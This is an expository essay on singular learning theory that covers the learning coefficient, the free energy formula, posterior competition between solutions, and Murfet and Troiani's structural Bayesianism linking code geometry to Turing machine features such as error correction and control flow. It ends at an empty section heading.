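# How the internal structure of neural networks relates to the geometry of the Bayesian posterior

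## Bayesian posteriors, flat directions and the learning coefficient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets them so that the function fits the data. Many different settings fit equally well, and around almost any one of them there are directions in which the parameters can change while the network still computes the same function. Bayesian statistics assigns a probability distribution to all the possible settings, called the posterior, which is high where the fit is good and low where it is bad. Its shape near a trained network depends on which parameter changes affect the function, and how much. Some researchers hold that this shape also reflects the network's internal organisation, meaning its symmetries, its modules and the algorithm it runs. Much of their work is based on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian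 statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded around 2000, and most of the arguments involve the theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient.

### From a loss to a posterior

Write w for the full list of parameters and d for how many there are. Read as a statistical model, a network assigns to every input x a probability p(y|x, w) for each possible output y. A language model does so outright, since it outputs probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. A network that predicts a number does so once one adds bell-shaped noise around its prediction. On n examples the negative log-likelihood is

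Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w),

the average surprise per example, with natural logarithms throughout. Engineers minimise the same quantity under the name of cross-entropy or, with bell-shaped noise and up to constants, as the mean squared error. L(w) without the subscript is the average over the whole source of the data instead of a sample. Part of L no model can remove, because the outputs themselves may be random. Subtract that part and the remainder is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K(w), which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. K and L differ by a constant, so they have the same valleys.

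A prior φ(w) spreads probability over the parameters before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood of the data:

posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)).

Because the loss is multiplied by n in the exponent, small differences in loss produce large differences in posterior density. If two settings have the same prior density and their losses differ by 0.01 per example, after 1,000 examples the better one has e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the posterior density of the other. A tempered posterior has nβLₙ(w) in the exponent, where the inverse temperature β is 1 in ordinary Bayesian inference. Smaller values of β flatten the distribution, and as β grows without limit the mass concentrates on the maximum-likelihood parameters. Researchers studying one trained network usually want only the local posterior, which is restricted to a small ball around the trained parameters or kept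 near them by a penalty on distance. The local posterior is usually tempered as well.

Density at a point settles little, since a single point has probability zero. What matters is mass, the density added up over a region. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of its mass before normalisation:

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

A region of parameter space can have low free energy because it contains a few parameters that fit the data very well or many that fit it fairly well. Most of the theory is about how much extra volume a region needs to make up for a worse fit.

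### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics derives that rate from the Fisher information matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected product of the slopes of log p(y|x, w) along wᵢ and wⱼ, and the matrix measures how fast the predictions change as the parameters move. The introductory essay *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains that the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of K, the matrix of second derivatives, at any parameter that reproduces the truth exactly. The Fisher matrix therefore gives the quadratic rise of the error around that point. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is invertible everywhere, and as singular otherwise. Linear regression on non-redundant inputs is regular.

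Neural networks are singular. For example, a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output can have the prediction a·b·x, where a is the weight into the hidden unit and b is the weight out of it. Doubling a and halving b leaves the prediction unchanged, and when b is zero, a can take any value without affecting the prediction. Larger networks have many such freedoms, and their hidden units can also be swapped with one another. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That’s Good* that the Fisher matrix is non-invertible at every nontrivial setting of the weights for feedforward networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero). The general term for this is degeneracy, which means that the loss stays flat or rises more slowly than a parabola along some directions.

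Degeneracy breaks the standard way of computing a free energy. Laplace's approximation replaces the loss near its minimum w₀ by a parabola with Hessian H, which turns the posterior there into a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve whose integral one can write down:

Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(w₀) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constant.

Keeping only the two terms that grow with n gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), in which every parameter adds half of log n to the penalty, regardless of what it does. But if H has a zero eigenvalue, its determinant is zero, the logarithm is minus infinity, and the formula assigns an infinite mass to a region whose mass is finite. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) therefore states that BIC and the older Akaike criterion are not valid for singular models. Murfet and Wei's paper points to an argument that fails because the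 approximation behind BIC does not apply, namely that one should almost never choose a deep network because its huge d gives it a large BIC penalty.

Replacing d/2 with r/2, where r is the number of directions with positive curvature, works for the mildest kind of degeneracy, in which the flat directions are exactly flat and all the others are parabolic. It does not work in general, and the way it fails motivates a different notion of dimension.

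### Dimension as a rate of shrinking

Suppose one accepts every parameter near w₀ whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε shrinks the volume shrinks too, and the learning coefficient records how fast. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the law as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

for small ε, with a constant c, a positive rational number λ and a whole number m, the multiplicity. When the set of acceptable parameters lies in a small ball around one solution, λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of that solution. Algebraic geometers have their own name for it, the real log canonical threshold. A lower λ means that more volume remains as the tolerance tightens, and hence a more degenerate solution.

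Three small cases show what λ responds to. Each has its minimum at the origin.

When K = u² + v², the acceptable set is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1, which is the regular-model value d/2 with d = 2.

K = (u + v)² still has two parameters, but only their sum matters. (A model that predicts (u + v)·x has this loss if the true answer is always zero, the noise has variance one and x² averages 2.) The acceptable set is a strip along the line u + v = 0. Its width is proportional to √ε and its length depends on the ball but not on ε, so its area scales as ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. The Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0, so half the number of positive eigenvalues gives the correct λ.

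K = w⁴ has one parameter, and any move away from w = 0 raises the loss. But the second derivative at zero is zero, so counting positive curvatures would give the model dimension zero, as if w had no effect. The acceptable set is the interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). Its length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Tightening the tolerance ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 10,000, the strip's area by a factor of 100, and the interval's length by a factor of only 10.

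Curvature, by contrast, does not change λ. With K = 100u² + v², the disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but the area is still proportional to ε. Making the valley a hundred times sharper in this way adds log 10, about 2.3, to the free energy, regardless of the number of examples n. An extra half unit of λ adds ½ log n, which is 6.9 at a million examples and keeps growing with n. The main objection in Murfet and Wei's paper to accounts of "flat minima" based on the eigenvalues of the Hessian is that the number of constrained directions and the power of the distance that constrains them matter most, while the steepness of those directions comes second.

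For more complicated functions the exponent is hard to read off, but it can be found using a theorem from algebraic geometry, Heisuke Hironaka's resolution of singularities. The theorem guarantees new coordinates in which K is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)···, while the volume element picks up factors u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂)···. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and all local patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum in the same patch. For the disc, substituting u = s and v = s·t gives K = s²(1 + t²), and the area element du dv becomes |s| ds dt. The factor 1 + t² never vanishes, so it doesn't affect the exponent. This leaves k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. For the one-unit network above, with a true answer of zero and the same noise and inputs, K = a²b². Both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2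 and m = 2, and the volume has a logarithmic factor because the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross.

*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) collects several general facts about λ. A regular model has λ = d/2, and a singular model has λ between zero and d/2, provided that the prior is positive at the degenerate points. (Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" prior, is zero at those points and raises λ to d/2 or more.) If K is a sum of functions of separate parameters and the prior factorises in the same way, their coefficients add, so u² + w⁴ has λ = 3/4. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse does not change the LLC. This is an advantage over measures based on the Hessian, some of which change when a network's weights are rescaled in a way that leaves its function the same.

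In terms of information, the learning coefficient λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter with half the current error, in the limit of small errors. It depends on the data as well as the model, so if the input distribution changes, parameter directions that used to affect the error may stop affecting it.

### The free energy formula

At n examples the posterior weights each parameter by roughly exp(−nK), which is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is well above it. So the mass near a solution is about the volume V(1/n), or n^(−λ), times the factor exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) for how well the solution itself fits. Take the negative logarithm, and Watanabe's free energy formula appears:

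Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded.

This formula has the form of BIC with λ in place of d/2. Tempering multiplies the first term by β and leaves the coefficient of log n unchanged. Watanabe used this in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) to obtain the free energy from an average loss at inverse temperature 1/log n. Researchers now estimate the LLC of large networks with sampling methods derived from this approach.

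Proving the one-line heuristic takes a good part of a book because the loss on a finite sample fluctuates around its average, and these fluctuations are hard to control near a singularity. The proof therefore requires the parameter space to be compact (closed and bounded), the prior to be smooth and positive at the solution, and the average loss to be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. It also requires "relatively finite variance", meaning that the optimal parameters all give the same predictions and that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between an optimal parameter and a nearby one stays below a fixed multiple of its mean. The formula for a neighbourhood further requires w₀ to be at least as degenerate as any equally good parameter nearby.

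It is uncertain how much of this holds for real networks. The variance condition holds automatically in regular models, and also when some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Researchers can arrange an exact match in synthetic experiments by generating the data from a network of the same kind. For experiments on real data, Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is. Where it fails, the free energy can behave differently. Analyticity is also doubtful for ReLU networks because they have kinks, though *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* describes the results as likely to extend to them. The formula also applies in the limit of infinite data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the theory "inherently asymptotic" and aims to develop a version for finite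 samples. Finally, the formula describes the posterior and does not establish whether gradient descent ends up where the posterior has its mass.

### Two solutions in competition

The formula applies region by region, which makes it possible to compare solutions inside one and the same network. Take two solutions with the same loss and with coefficients λ₁ and λ₂. The terms in n cancel. The ratio of the posterior mass around the first to the mass around the second is exp(F₂ − F₁), which to leading order is

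n^(λ₂ − λ₁).

With 10,000 examples, a difference of 2 in λ gives odds of a hundred million to one, before any correction from the smaller terms. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) states the general principle that, among solutions of equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. This is called internal model selection. It compares regions of a single parameter space by their free energy, as statisticians have long compared whole models. The posterior already reflects this comparison, so no separate selection step is needed.

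When the losses differ, n decides. Suppose that solution A is worse than solution B by 0.01 per example but has a λ lower by 5. Dropping the smaller terms, the difference in free energy is

F(A) − F(B) = 0.01n − 5 log n.

A has the greater mass as long as this difference is negative. At 1,000 examples it is 10 − 34.5, so A has about e^24.5 times the mass of B despite its worse fit. The masses are equal when n = 500 log n, at n ≈ 4,170. At 5,000 examples, B has more than a thousand times the mass of A. The switch is sharp because these are differences of logarithms. If the bounded terms differ by 5 between the two solutions, the crossover shifts by more than 500 examples.

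Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, looked for such a switch in a real but tiny network. The network compresses six inputs, only one of them active at a time, into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. Each input has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the arrow tips form a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, and a pentagon only five. The network has 18 parameters, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 9. The hexagon has λ = 8.5, because rotating the whole figure doesn't change the output. The pentagon has λ = 7, because the two weights and the bias (an added constant) of the omitted input are also free within limits, and these three free directions lower λ by another 1.5. The pentagon's loss is higher, at 0.069 against 0.048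 for the hexagon.

With these values, the free energy formula predicts a change from pentagon to hexagon near 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for a range of n, with ten datasets for each, and sorted the samples by the shape of the polygon. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples, which is good agreement for an asymptotic formula at such a small n. Below 400 examples their sorting becomes unreliable, and they consider it hard to determine by theory alone whether the formula is valid in a given range. The only degeneracy in the pentagon and the hexagon is the mild kind, free directions, so this experiment tests the competition between loss and λ more than the harder parts of the theory.

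Murfet and Troiani (2026) similarly remark in *Programs as Singularities*, a study of Bayesian inference over computer programs, that a program that gives some wrong answers can have most of the posterior probability at small and moderate n, provided it fits well on average and has a small λ. They also expect the lower-order terms to matter a good deal for programs, and call the emphasis on λ a starting point for the theory. Watanabe cautions that the region with the least free energy is in general not the one that predicts new data best.

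A low λ means that a function is simple relative to a particular model and the way its parameters represent functions. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with the model w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity is simpler by any ordinary standard, but it has the higher λ. Near w = 1, where the model computes the identity, λ is 1/2. Near w = 0, where it computes the lookup table, the output barely changes with w, and λ is 1/16. They consider the example contrived and suggest that the weights of a real network are more like source code than like a parameter that interpolates between two ready-made functions. Whether a low λ indicates ordinary simplicity in real networks depends heavily on this conjecture.

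Suppose a model with a single parameter predicts w²(w − 1)·x, where the true answer is again always zero, the noise has variance one and x² averages 2. Then K = w⁴(w − 1)², which has minima at w = 0 and w = 1. The model computes the same function at both points, but λ is 1/4 at the first and 1/2 at the second. With a uniform prior, the posterior mass near zero exceeds the mass near one by a factor of about ten at 10,000 examples and about thirty at a million. The posterior therefore puts different amounts of mass near two parameters that no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish. Here the difference comes only from the choice of polynomial. In a trained network, two parameter settings with the same behaviour may differ in the steps that produce it, in which parts depend on which, and in what can be removed without harm. The question is whether the geometry of the posterior reflects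 how a model computes or only what it computes.

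## The view that the posterior responds to how a model computes

Murfet and Troiani hold that the posterior reflects how a model computes, a view they call structural Bayesianism. In *Programs as Singularities*, first circulated in April 2025 and revised in September 2026, they write that the posterior concentrates on programs that "not only predict well but predict properly". Their argument starts from a standard distinction in computer science. A function pairs inputs with outputs, an algorithm is a procedure for getting from one to the other, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Statisticians tend to identify a model with the probabilities it assigns, which leaves out the procedure. According to structural Bayesianism, the ordinary rules of Bayesian model comparison can still lead the posterior to favour one of two algorithms that make identical predictions, because of how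 that algorithm is organised internally.

### The argument

The posterior can give different mass to the neighbourhoods of two parameters that make the same predictions. The two parameters have the same likelihood on every dataset, but the mass around each also depends on its neighbours' predictions. Between solutions of equal loss, the neighbourhood with the lower λ has more mass once n is large. This last step is a theorem under the conditions of Watanabe's proof.

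A small change to one weight of a network alters the strength of only one connection, so the neighbours of a solution can be interpreted as slightly altered versions of the algorithm it runs. This interpretation suits some parametrisations better than others. For example, in the model that interpolates between the identity and a lookup table, changing w alters the mixture of two complete functions but doesn't change any step inside either one.

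Some parameter changes don't affect the output, perhaps because no input in the data uses the altered part. Others do, but a change elsewhere can cancel the effect, as halving b cancels doubling a in the network that predicts a·b·x. In both cases, it follows mathematically that a larger volume of good parameters surrounds the solution, which is what a low λ measures.

The argument concludes that the pattern of harmless and mutually cancelling changes reflects how the parts of the algorithm work together. If so, the probability the posterior assigns to a solution depends on the algorithm. Murfet and Troiani hypothesize that the geometry of K encodes the internal computational structure of Turing machines, and potentially of neural networks, and that this structure may be recoverable from data. They note that there is no general formal definition of a program's internal structure to compare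 the geometry with, so their evidence consists of worked examples.

The weak form of the hypothesis is that the posterior can put different mass on algorithms with the same predictions. The one-parameter model w²(w − 1)·x already shows that it can do so for parameters. The strong form is that the geometry carries enough information to identify how an algorithm is organised. A value of λ alone cannot do that, since many differently organised algorithms might share it. The strong form must therefore depend on the full shape of the loss around a solution, and testing it requires a setting in which "algorithm" and "small change to an algorithm" are defined exactly.

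### Programs as points in a continuous space

Turing machines provide such a setting. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, a finite set of internal states and a table of rules, which is its program. Each row of the table covers one combination of symbol and state, and specifies the symbol to write, the state to enter and the direction to move the head. However, tables are discrete, so they can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, and the set of tables therefore has no geometry.

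*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) filled this gap with an idea from physics. A program stored in magnetic memory is an equilibrium state of the material, which fluctuates among many microscopic configurations close to the intended one, so the program is never exactly a string of symbols. The paper therefore enlarged the set of codes to a space of probability distributions over code symbols, put a uniform prior on it and considered the posterior given examples of inputs and outputs. This made program synthesis, the search for a program that fits a set of examples, a problem in singular learning theory, in which each correct program is a singularity of K.

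Their main theorem connects λ to program length. With N symbols and M states available, each row of the table has N + M adjustable numbers. A machine that uses only N′ of the symbols and M′ of the states needs N′M′ rows, and the rest can vary freely. Hence

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) · c,

where c is the smallest product N′M′ among machines that solve the problem. A preference for low λ thus includes a form of Occam's razor, the old preference for short programs. But the theorem only gives an upper limit. Clift and colleagues remark that length depends on the number of symbols and states in use, whereas λ also depends on how the machine uses each of them. Structural Bayesianism grew out of this remark.

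Clift and colleagues also made the first estimates of λ for a synthesis problem, the task of deciding whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The parameter space has 30 dimensions, so a regular model would have λ = 15. Because there is a 14-dimensional family of solutions, λ is at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8. Sampling from the posterior gave estimates between 3.2 and 8.1, depending on the maximum string length and the temperature, with standard deviations from 1.0 to 3.5. Clift and colleagues call these estimates rough. They support the claim that the problem is strongly singular, but they apply to the problem as a whole and do not compare one algorithm with another.

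In his master's thesis, *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics*, which Murfet supervised at the University of Melbourne, Waring (2021) asks what distinguishes two algorithms for the same function, such as two ways of multiplying integers. Their code differs in so many incidental ways that it is a poor guide to the difference in meaning. Waring proposes looking at how programs come about. Following a suggestion of Alan Turing's, he treats a program as the limit of a learning process that gradually organises an initially unorganised machine.

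To make this precise, Waring orders synthesis problems by how specific they are, and approximates a program by a sequence of problems, each adding requirements to the one before. For a natural class of these problems, he proves that a set of polynomials, the fibre ideal, strongly controls the learning process. The geometry around the program changes as requirements are added, and the sequence of changes is meant to describe the program in a way that its final input-output behaviour does not. He presents this as a first step towards a geometric account of what programs mean. The account still lacked a systematic correspondence between particular features of the geometry and particular events that occur as the program runs.

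### Noisy codes and read errors

Murfet and Troiani construct the dictionary by supposing that a universal Turing machine reads its program unreliably. A universal Turing machine simulates another machine by keeping that machine's rule table on one tape, the description tape. For each simulated step, it scans the table for the row that matches the current symbol and state, copies the three instructions and carries them out. A noisy code replaces every instruction in the table with a probability distribution over possible instructions. For example, "enter the state *accept*" might become "enter *accept* with probability 0.99 and *reject* with probability 0.01". The noisy codes form a continuous space W, and the ordinary codes are its corners, where every instruction is certain. The input and the row labels are always exact.

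When the universal machine runs a noisy code w on an input x for a fixed number of steps, read errors make the final state random. This defines a statistical model p(y|x, w) of the final state y. The probability that the final state is wrong is e(x, w). If a machine M gives the right answer on every allowed input, then e is zero for all x at the corner [M], which is the code of M.

The universal machine draws a fresh sample each time it reads the description tape, so it may read an entry correctly once and wrongly the next time. The errors are more independent than they would be in a faulty physical computer, because if a later step uses an intermediate result several times, each use gets its own copy, recomputed from new readings. Murfet and Troiani concede that this model of noise is unusual. It comes from linear logic, which keeps count of how often a proof uses each assumption. Thomas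 Ehrhard and Laurent Regnier defined the derivative of a program in this logic as the sum of the results of altering only one copy of an input, taken over all the copies.

A computation path is a route by which one sample from the description tape reaches the final state. An error syndrome specifies, for every path, whether its sample is correct and, if not, which wrong value it has. The term comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. A syndrome fixes all the random choices, so it determines the universal machine's output, and one can check whether that output is right.

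Let the coordinate wᵢ be the probability of one particular wrong value in one particular entry. The influence function gᵢ(x), which is the slope of e(x, w) in that coordinate at [M], equals the number of syndromes with a single error of type i that make the output wrong on x. Suppose five paths start from an entry, and on some input x a single error on either of two of these paths makes the output wrong. Then gᵢ(x) = 2, and if the entry is misread with probability 0.001, the output is wrong with probability about 0.002.

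### From errors to curvature

Murfet and Troiani study the polynomial

H(w) = Σ q(x) · e(x, w)²,

the average squared probability of a wrong answer, where q(x) is the probability of the input x. Close to [M], the error probability e(x, w) is approximately Σ wᵢgᵢ(x). Squaring this and averaging over the inputs gives

H(w) ≈ Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)],

and therefore, at [M] itself and with no approximation,

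½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)].

So half the Hessian entry for two types of error is the average, over inputs, of the product of their influence functions. It is large if both errors do damage on the same inputs, and zero if no input is sensitive to both.

A point is nondegenerate if its Hessian is invertible. By the formula, the Hessian is flat along a direction (a₁, …, a_d) only if the average of (Σ aᵢgᵢ(x))² is zero, which requires Σ aᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every input that can occur. If the influence functions gᵢ are linearly independent, only a = 0 satisfies this, so the point is nondegenerate. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs and two types of error. If the first error affects only the first input and the second only the second, the influence functions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and H ≈ ½w₁² + ½w₂², which curves upwards in every direction. If both errors affect both inputs equally, the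 influence functions are both (1, 1), and H ≈ (w₁ + w₂)², which is flat along w₁ = −w₂ because the two errors have the same effect on every input.

There cannot be more independent influence functions than inputs. A code with more coordinates than there are inputs is therefore degenerate, however its author organised it. Any information about that organisation must come from which directions are flat and how steep the others are.

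Murfet and Troiani prove that every coefficient in the Taylor series of H at [M] is a combination of averages E[Aˢ(x)Aᵗ(x)], where Aˢ(x) counts the syndromes with error pattern s that make the output wrong on x. Only these averages vary from machine to machine. Suppose only one entry is noisy, and two machines compute the same function, but the first fails after misreading this entry once and the second only after misreading it twice. Near the corner, H behaves like w² for the first machine and like w⁴ for the second, so their learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, and with enough data the posterior favours the second.

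### How far the theorems reach

The posterior depends on K rather than on H. Murfet and Troiani prove that near a solution the ratio of the two stays between fixed positive bounds, so they have the same λ and their Hessians are flat in the same directions, although the steepness in other directions can differ. This requires mixing a small proportion μ of random guessing into both the true answers and the model's predictions. Otherwise the loss would be −log(1 − e), where e is the error probability, and would grow roughly in proportion to e instead of e².

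With the mixing, the quadratic form is accurate only where e is well below μ, and the posterior does not concentrate in that region until n is well above 1/μ. Murfet and Troiani suggest a μ so small that experiments would probably never reveal it, which implies an n well below 1/μ. At that n, the loss is still in the linear regime. Entries that cannot affect the answer can vary freely in both regimes, but the exponents inferred from the Hessian apply only in the limit of very large n.

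A further difficulty is that changes to different entries cannot compensate for one another within W. Each wᵢ is a probability and can only increase from zero, and influence functions are counts, so they are never negative. A sum of them can cancel only if some coefficients are negative, and a direction with negative coefficients leads out of W. The earlier example (w₁ + w₂)² has λ = 1/2 on the whole plane. At a corner, where w₁ and w₂ must both be at least zero, the region where it is less than ε is a triangle of area ε/2, and λ = 1, as if the two entries were independent. The Hessian is degenerate, but this does not raise the posterior. Murfet and Troiani note that the compensating directions in their main example point outside the space of noisy codes. In their construction, then, the posterior favours entries whose misreading does no harm, but not trade-offs between entries that each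 matter on their own. A network's weights can both increase and decrease, so a trade-off such as the one between a and b does add volume there.

The geometry also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani imagine one that recognises part of a program, looks up the result in a built-in table and skips the computation. The structure of the skipped part then does not affect the geometry. They conclude that internal structure belongs to the execution of a code and not to the code alone, and they do not expect any single geometry to be the right one for a given machine. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a given output, also depends on the universal machine, but only to a limited degree. No comparable result exists for the geometry, and it is unclear what form one would take. The fixed number of steps is another arbitrary choice, because a run with errors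 may go on long after the correct run would have halted. Clift and colleagues saw an opportunity in the dependence on the universal machine, because adding subroutines to the machine amounts to designing a higher-level programming language, and a better language might make programs easier to learn.

The dependence on parametrisation matters more for neural networks. Murfet and Troiani write that if programs are made continuous in an arbitrary way, λ will often still be related to program length, because unused parts of a code can vary freely, but will generally have no deeper relation to internal structure. They chose their own construction because in it a small change in W corresponds precisely to a meaningful disturbance of the running program. Nobody chose the parametrisation of neural networks for that reason. Changing a weight does disturb the computation locally, which makes the analogy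 plausible, but nobody has proved that these disturbances correspond to the steps of whatever algorithm the network has learned. The case for structural Bayesianism in networks therefore depends on experiments.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers in the field have found many circuits and internal representations by experiment, but they have little theory about why these exist or how they affect a network's behaviour in new situations. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Murfet co-wrote, argues that AI alignment needs such a theory. The paper defines alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do.

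Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues start by observing that most alignment techniques, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and training on human preferences, work by changing the data. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how the network generalises. But training data usually do not determine a single solution. Two networks can perform equally well on the training set, yet compute their answers in fundamentally different ways and behave differently on new kinds of input. Testing on familiar inputs cannot distinguish such networks, so the researchers consider it insufficient for assurances of safety.

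A more specific worry is that, because loss competes with λ, at moderate n a shortcut that satisfies most of the specification may hold more of the posterior than the intended behaviour does, even if that behaviour is the unique optimum. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent need not follow the posterior here.

If structural Bayesianism is right, researchers can study a network's organisation by measuring how its loss responds to small changes in the weights, without first guessing which circuits to look for. In Watanabe's theory, the coefficient λ that reflects this organisation also governs how well Bayesian predictions generalise to new examples from the same source. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope to build the mathematical foundations of interpretability on such links, a project they call "learning to read". Its counterpart, which they call "learning to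 write" or patterning, is choosing training data to produce an intended structure.

They discuss two opposing views. One is that machine learning has come this far by trial and error, without theory, and that this may be enough for alignment too. They answer that steam engines were first developed by tinkering, but engineers came to need thermodynamics when they raised pressures and temperatures and accidents followed. The other is that the relation between data, structure and generalisation may be too complicated to understand, so effort would be better spent on safeguards at deployment. They see the success of recent interpretability work as evidence against the extreme form of this view, but grant that the degree of understanding that safety requires may be out of reach.

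The theorems about Turing machines do not yet support all of this programme. Influence functions count errors only on inputs in the data, and no other inputs enter the Hessian formula, but the safety argument is about networks that agree on those inputs and differ on others. To predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, one has to identify the algorithm from the geometry and then work out what it would do, which requires the strong claim of structural Bayesianism. The weak claim would at most show which of several known solutions the posterior favours.

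## How program features appear in the geometry of a Turing machine's code

Because of the bound that Clift and colleagues proved, a preference for low λ is partly a preference for short programs. But two entries that are both in use can add different amounts to λ. Each possible misreading adds at most 1/2, and it adds less if the machine still gives the right answer after making that misreading once or twice. A short program in which every entry is critical can therefore have a higher λ than a longer program that tolerates errors.

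### Recovering from read errors

Suppose a machine gives the right answer on every input whenever the universal machine makes at most C read errors in the whole run. A wrong answer then requires at least C + 1 errors. Since an error of type i has probability wᵢ, every term of the error probability e(x, w) contains at least C + 1 of these factors. Every term of its square therefore contains at least 2(C + 1), so the Taylor series of H at the machine's code has no terms below degree 2(C + 1).

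A bound on λ follows by comparing volumes. If all the wᵢ are below r, then H is at most a constant times r^(2(C+1)). The region where H is less than ε thus contains a box whose sides are proportional to ε^(1/(2(C+1))). With d coordinates, the volume of the box is proportional to ε^(d/(2(C+1))), and so

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

Murfet and Troiani obtain the same bound from the Newton polyhedron, a convex region built from the exponents of the terms in the series. With C = 0 the bound is d/2, the value for a regular model. It falls to d/4 if the program can survive any single error, and to d/6 if it can survive any two.

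In this form, however, the result does not apply to any machine with more than one state. The output is the final state, so if the universal machine misreads the last state it has to write, no later step can correct the error. The September 2026 revision of the paper therefore fixes a set J of d_J allowed errors and gives all other errors probability zero. If the machine corrects every combination of up to C allowed errors, the learning coefficient of this restricted model is at most d_J/(2(C + 1)). The box argument also extends to the full model, where each excluded error adds at most 1/2 to the coefficient.

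A program can build in such protection by running a computation several times and taking a majority vote, as John von Neumann proposed in 1956 for machines with unreliable parts. Voting works here because the universal machine draws a fresh sample each time it reads an entry, whereas a permanently faulty entry would spoil every run in the same way.

But voting can also raise λ. A program with 100 possible errors, each of which spoils the answer on some input, has a λ of 50. If the machine runs the program three times using the same rows of the table, a wrong majority needs errors in two of the runs, and the 100 errors contribute only 25. The machine also needs rows that restart the program, count the runs and compare the results. If these rows introduce v further errors, each harmful by itself, they add v/2, so voting lowers λ only if v is less than 50. If every run needs its own copy of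 the program's rows, there are 300 possible errors that contribute 1/4 each, for a total of 75, which is already more than the 50 without voting.

Murfet and Troiani think that simple voting can help if the voting itself is free of errors. They consider it an important open question whether error correction can lower λ overall when the universal machine may also misread the rows that carry it out. Until someone answers it, the theorem supports a preference for the more robust of two otherwise comparable programs, but does not show that the posterior favours programs with added error correction.

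### Separate paths for separate inputs

Many programs first determine what sort of input they have and then run a different routine for each sort. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups, and the rows of the table into three blocks: one for each routine and one for the sorting. An error in the first routine cannot affect an input from the second group, because the machine never uses those rows on it. So if i is an error in the first routine and j an error in the second, at least one of gᵢ(x) and gⱼ(x) is zero for every input x. The average of their product is zero, and this average is half the Hessian entry for i and j. With the blocks in the order just given, the Hessian has the form

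| | Routine 1 | Routine 2 | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine 1** | H₁ | 0 | A₁₃ |
| **Routine 2** | 0 | H₂ | A₂₃ |
| **Sorting** | A₃₁ | A₃₂ | A₃₃ |

Murfet and Troiani call the zeros the geometric signature of control flow. In their theory, the zeros are also the simplest sign of modular organisation, because they separate two parts of a program that never work on the same input. The sorting rows generally have nonzero entries with both routines, because sending an input from either group to the wrong routine can make the answer wrong.

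For Turing machines, the converse partly holds. Influence functions are never negative, so an average of zero means that no input in the data is sensitive to both errors. It does not imply that the program has two routines, because two errors in the same routine may happen to harm different inputs, and an error that does no harm by itself has zeros in its whole row of the Hessian. Even this partial converse fails for neural networks, because changing a weight can have a positive effect on one input and a negative effect on another, and the products can cancel in the average.

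The pattern of zero blocks in the Hessian also depends on the choice of coordinates. Any smooth change of coordinates preserves the number of flat directions, but a rotation can fill the zero blocks or make the whole Hessian diagonal. Here the table's entries supply natural coordinates, and each coordinate belongs to a known row.

The block structure also does not lower λ. An error that is harmful by itself adds 1/2 to λ whether or not it shares its inputs with other errors. The separation is therefore visible in the Hessian but gives a program no advantage in the log n term of the free energy. The posterior would put more weight on programs with separate routines only if those routines reduced the number of harmful errors or made some of them less harmful.

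### Thirty directions around one machine

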